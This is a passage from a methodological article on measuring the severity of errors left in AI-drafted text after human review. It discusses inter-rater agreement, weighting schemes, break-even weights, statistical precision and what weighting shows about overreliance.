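| Deleted it | 10–11% | 21–25% |
| Added new marks, as a share of the earlier ones | 30–41% | 55–59% |

Translators who reviewed a colleague's error marks deleted more than a fifth of them and added many of their own. They changed the severity of at most about one in six of the errors they accepted. This is an upper limit because the changes counted also include changes to an error's type or the words it covered. The severity figure probably overstates agreement, since keeping a grade already on the screen is easier than arriving at the same grade alone.

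Riley and colleagues also compared translators' marks character by character, giving half credit where both marked a character but disagreed on severity. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, independent translators scored between 0.31 and 0.35. This score can't show how much of the disagreement is about severity, because it also falls when one translator underlines a word and another the whole phrase.

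A better method for AI drafts is to have several raters look for errors separately, combine their lists, and have each rater grade every error on the combined list. Otherwise, reported agreement on severity covers only the errors that more than one rater noticed, which are probably the most obvious ones.

### Evidence from medication errors

Dean and Barber (1999), in *A validated, reliable method of scoring the severity of medication errors*, asked 30 health professionals from four UK hospitals to score 50 errors from 0 (no potential effect) to 10 (death). Most of the variation in the scores came from differences between the errors, as it should. But a single judge's scores were not reliable enough. Dean and Barber required a generalizability coefficient, which is related to the intraclass correlation, of at least 0.8, and they had to average the scores of at least four judges to exceed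 that.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k judges as kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one judge. Four judges reach 0.8 if r is 0.50, and three reach it if r is 0.57. Since three weren't enough, one judge's reliability was probably between these values. *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study* (Assunção-Costa, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) cites a Brazilian validation of the same scale that required at least three judges.

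In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 users of a medication-error database sorted 27 scenarios into the nine fixed categories of the NCC MERP index. Their kappa was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.81). It rose to 0.74 when the researchers merged the nine categories into six, though the confidence intervals overlap. Merging categories leaves raters fewer boundaries to disagree on, but it also discards distinctions that a user might need.

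*The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) describes two surveys of hospital quality and safety managers. Agreement between the managers (kappa) was 0.51 for one version of the scale and 0.47 for the next. In three of nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of the managers chose the same harm level. Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston (2015) found relatively poor agreement when nurses applied AHRQ's definitions to error scenarios.

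A small team that trains together can do much better. In the Australian trial of an electronic medication system, Westbrook and colleagues had pharmacists classify the same patient records and then meet to discuss their differences. Each pharmacist had to agree well with the most experienced one before collecting data independently. The lowest kappa for severity was 0.76 at that stage and 1.0 a year later. This agreement shows that the pharmacists had learned to grade as their senior colleague did, but a team at another hospital might have learned to grade differently.

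*Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool* tested a scale for rating how much pharmacists' interventions matter, using raters from a wide range of German hospitals. Agreement remained poor even after the raters were trained. The researchers suggest that the scale may still be useful in small groups with shared standards.

### Evidence from software

Bug trackers offer a natural test of agreement because different people sometimes report the same bug. Tian, Ali and colleagues examined such duplicates from OpenOffice, Mozilla and Eclipse in *On the Unreliability of Bug Severity Data* (2016), and found that about 51% had inconsistent severity labels. Some of these labels may differ because the reporters saw different effects of the same bug, not because they judged severity differently.

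CVSS replaces the single label with narrow questions, but people answer those differently too. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 users of an earlier version of CVSS and found inconsistent answers even for very common kinds of vulnerability. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave the same vulnerabilities different severity ratings than they had the first time.

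### Why raters disagree

Many disagreements come from levels whose definitions barely differ. Managers who used the older AHRQ scale had trouble separating "injury limited to additional treatment" from "temporary harm". In the newer version, they confused moderate harm with the levels on either side of it. Better instructions may not help if a scale's levels overlap. In the 2007 test of the NCC MERP index, participants who had a paper or computer-based decision aid agreed no better than those who had only the index.

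Popov and colleagues gave their translators a five-level scale whose instructions have the same weakness. The instructions describe levels 4 and 5 together, as errors that "significantly distort meaning" or mislead readers, and levels 2 and 3 together, as errors that mainly affect readability. A translator can easily tell a 2 from a 5, but has little guidance on whether an error is a 4 or a 5.

Raters may also disagree because they have to guess at missing facts. A missed dose of a blood thinner is more dangerous for a patient with a new mechanical heart valve than for one who was about to stop the drug. If the case description lacks this detail, one rater may imagine the first patient and another the second. The CLEO researchers thought their concise case descriptions might have given raters too little information. Longer descriptions would help, but they take more time to read, and someone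 must decide which facts to include.

Expertise seems to matter more for finding errors than for grading them. Dean and Barber found that a judge's profession did not affect reliability. When Walsh, Harik and colleagues had clinicians rate eight types of adverse event, pharmacists were only slightly more consistent than physicians and nurses. In the AHRQ surveys, limiting the newer results to more experienced raters raised the kappa from 0.47 to 0.58.

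Raters differ much more in the errors they find. Popov and colleagues' professional translators marked 4.66 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 in the original annotations from the Conference on Machine Translation. The professionals found 90% of the errors in the original annotations, which included only 21% of the errors the professionals marked. The professionals also spent about 11 times as long on each segment, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from skill and how much from time.

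Knowing the outcome can also bias a rater. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, gave anaesthetists pairs of cases that were identical except for whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings of "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one. The physicians were judging the quality of care, not the severity of an error, but a rater grading potential harm could easily make the same mistake, seeing death as the likely result because the patient died, or underrating the danger of an error because a pharmacist caught it.

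Dean and Barber's method avoids this because judges don't need to know what happened. In studies of AI drafts, raters also shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote the text or whether the reviewer corrected the error.

### Whether disagreement is inherent in language

Lommel and colleagues argue that low agreement on single sentences is "not a bug, but a feature". They think linguists disagree about the boundaries, types and severity of errors because language is ambiguous and readers interpret it through different experience, not because the linguists are poorly qualified. They expect agreement to improve with larger samples, training and monitoring.

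Some of the original disagreement came from oversight rather than ambiguity. Translators in the re-annotation study kept finding errors that had been missed the first time, even when they reviewed their own work. Reviewing also raised character-by-character agreement from 0.31–0.35 to 0.36–0.39. Riley and colleagues measured agreement between separate groups of translators, so the improvement didn't come from one group copying the other's marks.

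Ambiguity also can't easily explain why some raters are consistently stricter than others. Freitag and colleagues used six professional raters for each language pair, and each rater marked a similar number of segments from the same ten systems. The English–German raters' average scores were within about 20% of the mean, and the Chinese–English raters' within about 30%. The most lenient Chinese–English rater gave an average of 3.50 penalty points per segment and the strictest gave 6.27, over about 10,000 segments each. If the raters had only read ambiguous sentences differently, each would have been harsher on some and more lenient on others, and most of the differences should have cancelled out.

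A larger sample therefore reduces random disagreement but not a rater's habitual strictness. Lommel and colleagues are also unclear about how large a sample is enough. They cite earlier work showing that a dependable score needs more than 3,400 words and that even 2,000 words leave considerable uncertainty, but they also say that low agreement stops being a serious problem at about 300 words.

A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. Translators' marks still agreed poorly after review, and translators changed or deleted about a third of a colleague's marks but less than a fifth of their own. Some of this disagreement probably reflects real differences in interpretation. But ambiguity in language is less relevant to many errors in AI drafts. For example, two physicians can interpret a sentence about a wrong dose the same way and still disagree about what the dose would do to the patient.

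### How disagreement changes scores

The 1,000-word text with 12 minor and 3 major errors has 27 penalty points and narrowly passes as technical help. If another rater calls one of the major errors critical, the penalty rises to 47 points and the text clearly fails, even though the raters agree on the severity of the other 14 errors.

The severity-weighted miss rate can change even more. Suppose a draft has five minor and four major errors, worth 25 points in total, and the reviewer corrects everything except one major error. The miss rate is 5 ÷ 25 = 20%. If a second rater calls the remaining error critical, the miss rate rises to 25 ÷ 45 = 56%.

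Such differences can cancel out in a large sample. If the three levels in the table of 100 errors carry weights of 1, 5 and 25, raters A and B both total 500 points even though they disagree about 26 errors. Equal totals therefore don't mean that raters agree on individual errors. Totals are adequate for comparing two systems over thousands of segments, but not for deciding whether one clinician's signed note was safe.

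Differences in raters' habitual strictness don't cancel out, and they can be larger than the differences between systems. In the Chinese–English data from Freitag and colleagues, the eight machine systems averaged between 5.03 and 5.85 points per segment, while the raters' averages ran from 3.50 to 6.27. If a lenient rater had graded the worst system and a strict one the best, the order could easily have reversed. Freitag and colleagues recommend using the same raters for the corresponding segments of different systems where possible. Similarly, in a study of reliance on AI, each rater would grade outputs from both groups, such as notes written with and without an AI draft.

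### Combining several raters

Averaging is the usual remedy for random disagreement, and it works well when raters use a numerical scale, but the average can still reflect the panel's scoring habits. Assunção-Costa and colleagues averaged four judges' scores for errors at a Brazilian hospital and got a mean severity of 5.2, compared with 2.7 in Dean and Barber's original study. The Brazilian errors may have been more dangerous or the judges stricter, and the researchers say they don't know the reason.

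Averaging also pulls scores away from the ends of the scale, because an error averages 10 only if every judge gives it a 10. In the Brazilian study, the highest average was 7.7, and 83% of the errors had combined scores in the moderate band.

With named levels, the choice of rule can matter more than the choice of raters. Suppose two raters call an error minor and a third calls it critical:

| Rule | Result | Points |
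|---|---|---|
| Take the majority grade | Minor | 1 |
| Give the highest grade that all raters support | Minor | 1 |
| Number the levels 1 to 3, average them and round | Major | 5 |
| Average the penalty points | Between major and critical | 9 |
| Take the highest grade | Critical | 25 |

The third rater may have overreacted, or may be the only one who knows that the drug interacts with another the patient takes. No rule for combining the grades can distinguish these cases, so it is worth first asking the raters to explain a disagreement this large.

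Requiring all raters to agree before calling an error harmful systematically lowers grades. To see by how much, suppose each of three raters independently recognises 80% of harmful errors and wrongly calls 5% of lesser errors harmful:

| Raters who must call the error harmful | Harmful errors recognised, out of 100 | Lesser errors called harmful, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99 | 143 |
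| At least two | 90 | 7 |
| All three | 51 | 0 |

Requiring raters to agree unanimously that an error is harmful, as the medical-advice benchmark NOHARM does, almost eliminates false alarms but misses half of the harmful errors. A majority rule is a better default for residual errors, with discussion of any error that only one rater considers harmful. Adding raters helps less in practice than in the table because real raters' mistakes are not fully independent. A poorly worded definition, for example, can mislead all of them at once.

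Anchored examples, which show raters a typical error at each level, address a vague scale more directly than combining raters, which leaves the scale vague. The most useful examples show how to grade errors that recur. The translation instructions from Popov and colleagues, for instance, suggest level 2 for a wrongly used dash and level 4 for ignoring the standard translation of a name. A hospital could similarly decide in advance how to grade a missing allergy or a wrong follow-up date. However, examples can't cover everything, and experts may disagree even when they wrote the scale. In *Reliability of Health Information on the Internet*, doctors who rated medical postings disagreed considerably even though they had devised the rating system themselves.

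### Language models as raters

A language model can grade thousands of errors cheaply, and NOHARM uses an automated grader for this reason. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had GPT-4o, a model that newer ones have since replaced, read records of AI agents' work and score each error from 0 to 10. They then converted the scores into three weights, using different bands from those in the model's instructions:

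| Score | Level in the model's instructions | Level in the final measure | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 | Low | Low | 0.25 |
| 3.5–5.5 | Medium | Low | 0.25 |
| 6–8 | High | Medium | 0.5 |
| 8.5–10 | Critical | High | 1 |

An error that the model rates as high in severity, such as exposing personal information, therefore counts as medium. Small differences in judgement also matter at the conversion's boundaries, where raising a score from 5.5 to 6, or from 8 to 8.5, doubles the weight. Raising it from 1.5 to 5.5 doesn't change the weight. For each task with at least one broken rule, the measure uses only the highest weight.

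The examples in the instructions are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to adapt this scale to accepted drafts. They list "wrong output" under low severity but put rate limits, which restrict how often an agent can use a service, under medium. A model that followed them literally would grade a wrong dose as less severe than a delay. The instructions also tell the model to consider context and actual impact, so it may depart from the examples, but two models could reasonably resolve this conflict differently. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model as the judge raises its own reliability concerns.

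Repeated runs of one model are not independent raters, although the model may give the same answer every time and so look more reliable than a person. If its grade rests on a mistake about a drug's risks, all its runs will probably share that mistake, and averaging them won't remove it. Researchers should compare the model's grades with those of several people, and report separately how often it detects errors that those people consider harmful.

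Models can also miss errors altogether. In the comparison by Popov and colleagues, two automatic systems, one based on GPT-4o, found only 33% and 44% of the errors the professional translators marked. Current models may do better.

A model's marks can help human annotators even when the model misses many errors. In the re-annotation study, translators who started from a model's marks generally came closer to the reviewed human annotations than translators who started without them, and they took slightly less time. They kept only about 48% of the model's marks unchanged and marked many errors it had missed.

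Raters may accept whatever the model has marked. To test this, Riley and colleagues planted false errors, all labelled major, among genuine marks from a human rater. The translators reviewing the marks left an average of 13% of the false errors unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German, and one translator left 79%. A project that uses a model to suggest severity grades could plant false grades in the same way to identify raters who don't check them.

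### Agreement and actual harm

Raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong about how dangerous an error is. To check for this, Dean and Barber included 16 published errors with known outcomes and concluded that their scores were valid. This check is better evidence than agreement alone, but it can only show whether errors with worse outcomes tended to get higher scores. Published cases are also unlikely to be typical, since an error that kills someone is more likely to reach a journal than the same error when it does no harm.

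Raters can agree closely on the severity of errors even when few of those errors cause harm. In the Australian trial, pharmacists agreed closely on severity, but the panels that examined patients' records linked few of the potentially harmful errors to actual harm. The ratings of potential harm may all have been correct, because an error that could injure someone often doesn't.

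## When weighting can reverse a comparison

A plain count favours the reviewer who leaves fewer errors, while a severity-weighted count may favour one who leaves more errors but milder ones. Whether the two counts disagree depends on the weights and on how many errors of each severity each reviewer leaves. For some pairs of reviewers, no sensible weights could reverse the comparison.

### Two reviewers of one draft

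Suppose an AI draft contains 14 cosmetic errors, 5 functional errors and 1 harmful error, and two reviewers each correct a copy of it. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, as in MQM, the results are:

| | Cosmetic | Functional | Harmful | All errors | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the draft | 14 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 64 |
| Left by reviewer A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 37 |
| Left by reviewer B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 13 |

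The plain miss rate is 5/20 = 25% for A and 9/20 = 45% for B. The severity-weighted miss rate is the points left divided by the points in the draft, which is 37/64 = 58% for A and 13/64 = 20% for B. A looks much more careful than B by the plain rate but much less careful by the weighted rate.

If the harmful error is a tenfold overdose, most people would rather have B check their notes. Equal weights can produce similarly odd results for AI answers. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), an answer that names the wrong capital of France scores higher than one that names Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing.

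But the reversal depends on a single error. If A had also caught the overdose, it would have left 12 points (19%), slightly fewer than B.

### The break-even point

To find which weights reverse the order, give a cosmetic error 1 point, a functional error *a* points and a harmful error *b* points. Both reviewers worked on the same draft, so it is enough to compare the points they left:

A's points − B's points = (2 + 2*a* + *b*) − (8 + *a*) = *a* + *b* − 6

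A is worse exactly when *a* + *b* is more than 6, because A left one more functional error and one more harmful error than B, but six fewer cosmetic errors.

| Weights | *a* + *b* | A's miss rate | B's miss rate | Worse reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 25% | 45% | B |
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 33% | 37% | B |
| 1, 2, 4 | 6 | 36% | 36% | Tie |
| 1, 5, 25 | 30 | 58% | 20% | A |
| 1, 8, 24 | 32 | 54% | 21% | A |

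To choose between these reviewers, someone only has to decide whether one functional and one harmful error together are worse than six cosmetic ones, without settling whether a harmful error deserves 25 points or 10.

A study could also drop the cosmetic errors and count the rest equally. A then leaves 3 of the 6 remaining errors (50%) and B leaves 1 (17%), so the order reverses without any further weighting. In scanned text, ignoring trivial errors achieves part of what weighting does. Nguyen and Zang showed readers pairs of transcriptions that the plain character error rate and their severity-weighted rate had ranked in opposite orders. The scores agreed with the readers' choices this often:

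| Score | English | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity-weighted rate | 71% | 79% | 78% |
| Plain rate that ignores case, spacing and punctuation | 58% | 80% | 60% |

Weighting helped in English and Chinese but not in Vietnamese. It may have helped partly because the readers were trained to use the same idea of severity as the weights.

Researchers can calculate break-even weights for any weighted sum. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, and gives 25 of its 100 points for how easy the result is to edit. It compared a specialised workflow with a direct one, then calculated the editability weight at which each difference between them would change sign, keeping the other weights in proportion.

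| Model | Specialised minus direct, at the default weight of 25 | Break-even editability weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | +3.16 | 45.8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | +0.04 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.5 in Claude Code | −2.21 | 7.2 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | −2.41 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3.05 | None (below 0) |

For MiniMax-M3, the difference between the two workflows changes sign almost exactly at the default weight, but only because they scored practically the same. A break-even point is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the difference.

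A related approach measures what share of all possible weights give the same ranking. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) warns that if small adjustments to the weights change a ranking, the chosen weights can look cherry-picked. For the two reviewers, if the weights add up to 1 and never fall as severity rises, A is worse under about two-thirds of the combinations. But this share counts every combination as equally plausible, including many that nobody would propose. The break-even point is more useful because readers can compare it with the weights they consider reasonable.

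### Comparisons that no weights can reverse

Some comparisons have no break-even point. To identify them, start at the worst level and keep a running total of the errors each reviewer left:

| Errors left | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 0 |
| Functional or harmful | 3 | 1 |
| All | 5 | 9 |

Suppose the weights are non-negative and never fall as severity rises. One profile is at least as good as another under all such weights if and only if none of its running totals is larger. Neither reviewer passes this test against the other, because A has larger totals in the top two rows and B has a larger total in the bottom row. If B had left four cosmetic errors instead of eight, B's overall total would have been 5, and B would have been at least as good as A under any such weights.

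To prove the rule, build the weights in steps. Let a cosmetic error cost *c*, a functional error *c* + *d*, and a harmful error *c* + *d* + *e*, where none of the steps is negative. Every error then costs *c*, every functional or harmful error costs a further *d*, and every harmful error costs *e* on top of that:

Points = *c* × all errors + *d* × functional or harmful errors + *e* × harmful errors

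With weights of 1, 5 and 25, the steps are 1, 4 and 20, so A has 1 × 5 + 4 × 3 + 20 × 1 = 37 points, as before. The counts 5, 3 and 1 are A's running totals. If none of B's running totals is larger than A's, no choice of steps can give B more points, which proves one direction.

For the other direction, if one of B's running totals is larger than A's, setting the step for that row to 1 and the other steps to 0 gives B more points. In the example, B's overall total is larger, so weights of 1, 1 and 1 make B worse. A's harmful total is larger, so weights of 0, 0 and 1 make A worse. Replacing the zero steps with very small ones gives the same result, so the rule doesn't depend on ignoring any level completely. The same proof works for any number of levels.

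Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. Stein, Mizzi and Pfaffenberger (1994), in *A stochastic dominance analysis of ranked voting systems with scoring*, applied it to elections in which candidates get points for each voter's ranking. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) applies it to surveys, where the order of two groups' average happiness holds under every increasing rescaling only if one group dominates the other. In a happiness survey, the bottom row of the table would be a tie because each group's shares add up to 100%. Reviewers can leave different numbers of errors, so the bottom row also matters when comparing them.

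Weights can still affect statistical significance when they can't affect the direction of a result. Nguyen Duc and Wolbers (2016), in *Weighted analysis of composite endpoints with simultaneous inference for flexible weight constraints*, reanalysed a trial of two antibiotics for enteric fever:

| Outcome | Gatifloxacin | Cefixime |
|---|---|---|
| Acute treatment failure or death | 1 of 92 | 20 of 77 |
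| Relapse | 2 of 92 | 6 of 77 |

Gatifloxacin had the lower rate of both outcomes, so no non-negative weights could favour cefixime. The difference was statistically significant when acute failure or death carried more than 10% of the total weight, and the researchers thought a lower weight would be unreasonable.

Rankings of AI models can be similarly robust. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tests agents on investment-banking tasks and weights its grading criteria at 1, 3, 5 or 10. The researchers recalculated the scores using equal weights, then 1, 2, 4 and 6, then 1, 9, 25 and 100. GPT-5.4 always came first, and no model moved by more than one place, probably because the higher-ranked models did better on criteria of every weight. Human reviewers may differ more in what they look for. One might read for style while another checks every dose, and that kind of difference can make their running totals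 cross.

The rule also assumes that both reviewers had the same draft. If they had different drafts, a reviewer who does better at every level can have the worse weighted miss rate:

| | Cosmetic errors missed | Harmful errors missed | Weighted miss rate (weights 1 and 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer C | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 101/260 = 39% |
| Reviewer D | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 45/150 = 30% |

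C looks worse only because C's draft had many more harmful errors, which both reviewers find harder to catch. It is best to give every reviewer the same drafts. Otherwise, researchers can apply each reviewer's miss rate at each severity level to one standard mix of errors. Epidemiologists do much the same when they compare death rates in populations with different age structures.

### How far weighting can move a miss rate

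The effect of weighting on a single miss rate has a simple limit. The weighted miss rate is the number of missed errors times their mean weight, divided by the number of all errors times their mean weight. Dividing this by the plain miss rate cancels the numbers of errors:

Weighted miss rate ÷ plain miss rate = mean weight of missed errors ÷ mean weight of all errors

The 20 errors in the draft have a mean weight of 64/20 = 3.2. The errors A missed have a mean weight of 7.4, so weighting multiplies A's miss rate by 7.4/3.2 = 2.3. The errors B missed have a mean weight of 1.4, so weighting multiplies B's miss rate by 0.45.

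The top weight is 25 and the mean weight of all the errors is 3.2, so weighting can multiply a miss rate by at most 25/3.2, or about 7.8. This happens only when a reviewer misses the harmful error and nothing else, which gives a plain rate of 5% and a weighted rate of 39%. The smallest multiplier is 1/3.2, or about 0.31, which applies when a reviewer misses only cosmetic errors.

The range is usually narrower because a draft contains a limited number of serious errors. The worst five errors A could have left are the harmful one and four functional ones, which add up to 45 points, or 70%. The mildest five would add up to 8%. So a plain miss rate of 25% on this draft could correspond to a weighted rate anywhere from 8% to 70%.

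Researchers who find that weighting has little effect should check how large the effect could have been. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) uses a benchmark of 150 items, with weights of 3 for life safety, 2 for compliance and 1 for general matters. The weights total 386, so the mean is 2.57 and weighting can raise an error rate by at most about 17% (3/2.57 ≈ 1.17). The actual increase averaged about 4%. For 87 of the 95 runs with detailed records, the interval for the difference between the weighted and unweighted rates included zero.

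These results are weak evidence that errors fall evenly across severity levels, because the top weight is only three times the bottom one and most items must have high weights for the mean to be 2.57. Weighting could lower an error rate more than it could raise it, to as little as 0.39 (1/2.57) times the unweighted rate.

### The statistical cost of weighting

Weighted totals are less precise than plain counts because they depend more on rare errors. Suppose a study finds 40 cosmetic errors, 8 functional errors and 1 harmful error in a set of accepted outputs. If errors occur independently, each count varies roughly as a Poisson variable, whose variance equals its expected value. Multiplying a count by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight:

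| Level | Count | Weight | Points | Variance of the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Functional | 8 | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmful | 1 | 25 | 25 | 625 |
| Total | 49 | | 105 | 865 |

The plain total of 49 has a standard error of √49 = 7, or 14% of the total. The weighted total of 105 has a standard error of √865 ≈ 29, or 28%. The harmful error contributes 24% of the points but 72% of the variance. Matching the plain total's relative precision would take almost four times as many outputs.

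Statisticians face the same problem with adjusted death rates, which are also weighted sums of small counts. A formula in *Applying the compound Poisson process model to the reporting of injury-related mortality* gives a 95% interval of 61 to 182 points for this total. Two formulas in *Evaluation of stability of directly standardized rates for sparse data* give 51 to 171 and 56 to 188. With any of these formulas, the true average could be anywhere from little more than half the observed total to well over one and a half times that total.

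Even these intervals may be too narrow, because errors in the same draft often share a cause. If an AI scribe mishears a drug's name, the wrong name may appear four times in one note. Researchers can allow for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole drafts, instead of individual errors, and recalculating the total each time.

The choice of weights also adds uncertainty. *Min and Max Scorings for Two-Sample Ordinal Data* (Kimeldorf, Sampson and Whitaker, 1992) calculates the smallest and largest test statistics that any increasing scores could produce. If both are significant, or neither is, the choice of scores doesn't affect whether the difference is significant.

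Researchers can also plan for several sets of weights. Nguyen Duc and Wolbers designed a hypothetical trial that counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths. With equal weights, it needed 700 patients per group. It needed 910 to allow valid conclusions under any weights that put death above stroke and stroke above heart attack. But when they considered only a narrow range of weights, based on estimates of healthy life lost, it needed 685. That was partly because those weights put the least emphasis on heart attacks, which they had assumed the treatment would prevent least effectively. Agreeing on a narrow range of weights beforehand can therefore require few extra patients, if any.

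### When a study finds no harmful errors

If the study had found the same 40 cosmetic and 8 functional errors but no harmful one, its weighted total would be 80, with an estimated standard error of about 15, or 19%. The result would look more precise than before only because, by chance, the study found no harmful error. If studies like this one find one harmful error on average, 37% of them will find none.

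A Poisson count with an average of 3 is zero about 5% of the time. A study that finds no harmful errors therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only an average above about 3 for a study of that size. Three harmful errors would add 75 points to the total of 80, nearly doubling it.

By the same reasoning, if none of 60 accepted notes contains a harmful error, the true share could still be as high as about 3/60, or 5%. Ruling out a share above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 notes without a harmful error.

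Reviewer B's perfect record on harmful errors is even weaker evidence, since the draft contained only one. A reviewer who misses 95% of harmful errors would still have a 5% chance of catching it. B would have to catch about 30 harmful errors without missing any to show a miss rate below 10%. Ordinary drafts may contain too few, so researchers may have to plant them.

### What to report

A study should start by reporting how many errors of each severity the drafts and the accepted outputs contain. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of voice systems, reports unweighted error rates first and uses its severity weights in only one column of results. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) publish the errors their software detects in converted documents alongside the scores, so users can apply their own penalties without rerunning the test.

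Researchers should choose their weights, or a range of weights, before they see the results. Otherwise they could pick whichever weights favour the reviewer or system they prefer. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), which is about how often AI answers cite particular sources, gives the same advice. It also recommends applying the same weights to both sides of a comparison.

Suppose a hospital allows weights of 2 to 5 for functional errors and 10 to 25 for harmful ones. A then has between 16 and 37 points and B between 10 and 13. With the same weights for both reviewers, the difference is *a* + *b* − 6, which runs from 6 to 24 points, so A is worse under every combination the hospital allows. Subtracting the ends of the two ranges gives a wider range, 3 to 27 points, but only by using different weights for each reviewer.

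The study should also give the break-even point, or state that none exists, and give an interval for the difference. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) recommends checking survey results in a similar way, by testing whether any increasing rescaling could reverse them and how extreme it would have to be. In its analysis of about 1.2 million US responses, no such rescaling could reverse the link between unemployment and people's rating of their lives.

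For the two reviewers, a report could state that the draft had 14 cosmetic errors, 5 functional errors and 1 harmful error, and that A left 2 cosmetic, 2 functional and 1 harmful, while B left 8 cosmetic, 1 functional and none that were harmful. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, A's miss rate is 58% and B's is 20%. A is worse under any weights that make one functional and one harmful error together outweigh six cosmetic ones. If the counts are independent and Poisson-distributed, the 24-point difference between the weighted totals has a standard error of about 27, so one draft isn't enough to tell which reviewer is more likely to leave dangerous errors in the next draft.

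## What severity weighting shows about overreliance

Reviewer B left eight of the draft's 14 cosmetic errors uncorrected, but may have been right to spend time on the dose rather than on finding misspellings. A plain count of errors makes this look like overreliance, which means accepting AI content that the reviewer should have corrected or rejected. Severity weights help to distinguish a sensible choice to leave minor errors from carelessness, although they aren't enough on their own.

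### When leaving an error is reasonable

Checking a draft is worthwhile only when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the effort of checking. Suppose one draft in ten contains an error that would waste an hour of someone's time, and an eight-minute check always finds it. The expected loss is 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes, so the check takes more time than it saves on average. If the error would waste ten hours, the expected loss is 60 minutes and the check is well worth doing.

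Real checks miss things, and a reviewer who finds an error still has to fix it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, allows for both by treating a check as a search. If the draft contains an error, the reviewer needs *t* minutes on average to find it. Fixing it takes *r* minutes, and leaving it costs someone *c* minutes later. In the first minute, the reviewer finds an error with a probability of roughly *p*/*t*, where *p* is the chance that the draft contains one, and finding it saves *c* − *r* minutes. That minute is worth spending only if it saves more than a minute on average, so checking pays when

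*p* > *t* ÷ (*c* − *r*)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to fix and 600 to deal with if it gets through, so checking pays once more than 0.85% of drafts contain one. Keeping the 5 minutes and inventing costs for three kinds of error gives very different thresholds:

| Error | Cost if left | Time to fix | Chance above which looking for it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic: a misspelt word | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 250%, so never |
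| Functional: a wrong clinic time | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 10% |
| Harmful: a wrong dose | 6,000 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.08% |

Searching for the misspelling would take more time than it saves, even if the reviewer knew that the draft contained one. If the reviewer happens to see a misspelling, correcting it is still worthwhile because it takes one minute and saves three.

In Lijo's model, a sensible reviewer keeps checking until the chance that an error remains has fallen to the threshold. With these costs, that reviewer would leave a functional error in up to one draft in ten and a harmful one in fewer than one in 1,000. Good review should therefore leave many cosmetic errors, some functional ones and almost no harmful ones, but an equal count treats each of these as a failure. An equal count can also miss the failures that matter, as when the overdose is the only error a reviewer leaves.

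*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 participants, who solved mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money, and when the AI's explanation was easier to check. These results show that people weigh the benefit of a correct answer against the effort of checking, but not that they weigh them correctly.

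The argument also justifies some troubling neglect. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking tools in dentistry and other healthcare, points out that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is absent. If a missing warning takes 20 minutes to find instead of 5, the threshold for looking is four times as high, however dangerous the omission. It would be better to make omissions quicker to find, for instance with a checklist of what the note should contain.

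Severity weighting also depends on whose losses are counted. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that shallow review becomes rational for a programmer when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. For a similar reason, *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of how much effort workers put into checking AI output, keeps the worker's payoff separate from the institution's. If a physician skips a two-minute check and exposes a patient to an expected loss of an hour, only the physician benefits, so a researcher grading overreliance has to count the patient's loss.

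Too much checking is also a mistake. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave AI models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a partner before relying on it, and skipping the test was the best choice in 32. Of the 108 unneeded tests the models ran, 61 had no value even before counting their cost, because no result could have changed the next decision. A person who checks a note but would sign it whatever the check found also wastes time.

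### Harm left behind and bad judgement

Harm can remain even when accepting an AI's answer unchecked was the right decision. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated people who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it. The severity-weighted measure of overreliance adds 1 point for accepting a wrong answer unchecked and half a point for a partly right one. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and accepting its answers unchecked is the best available choice. The measure still averages 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15.

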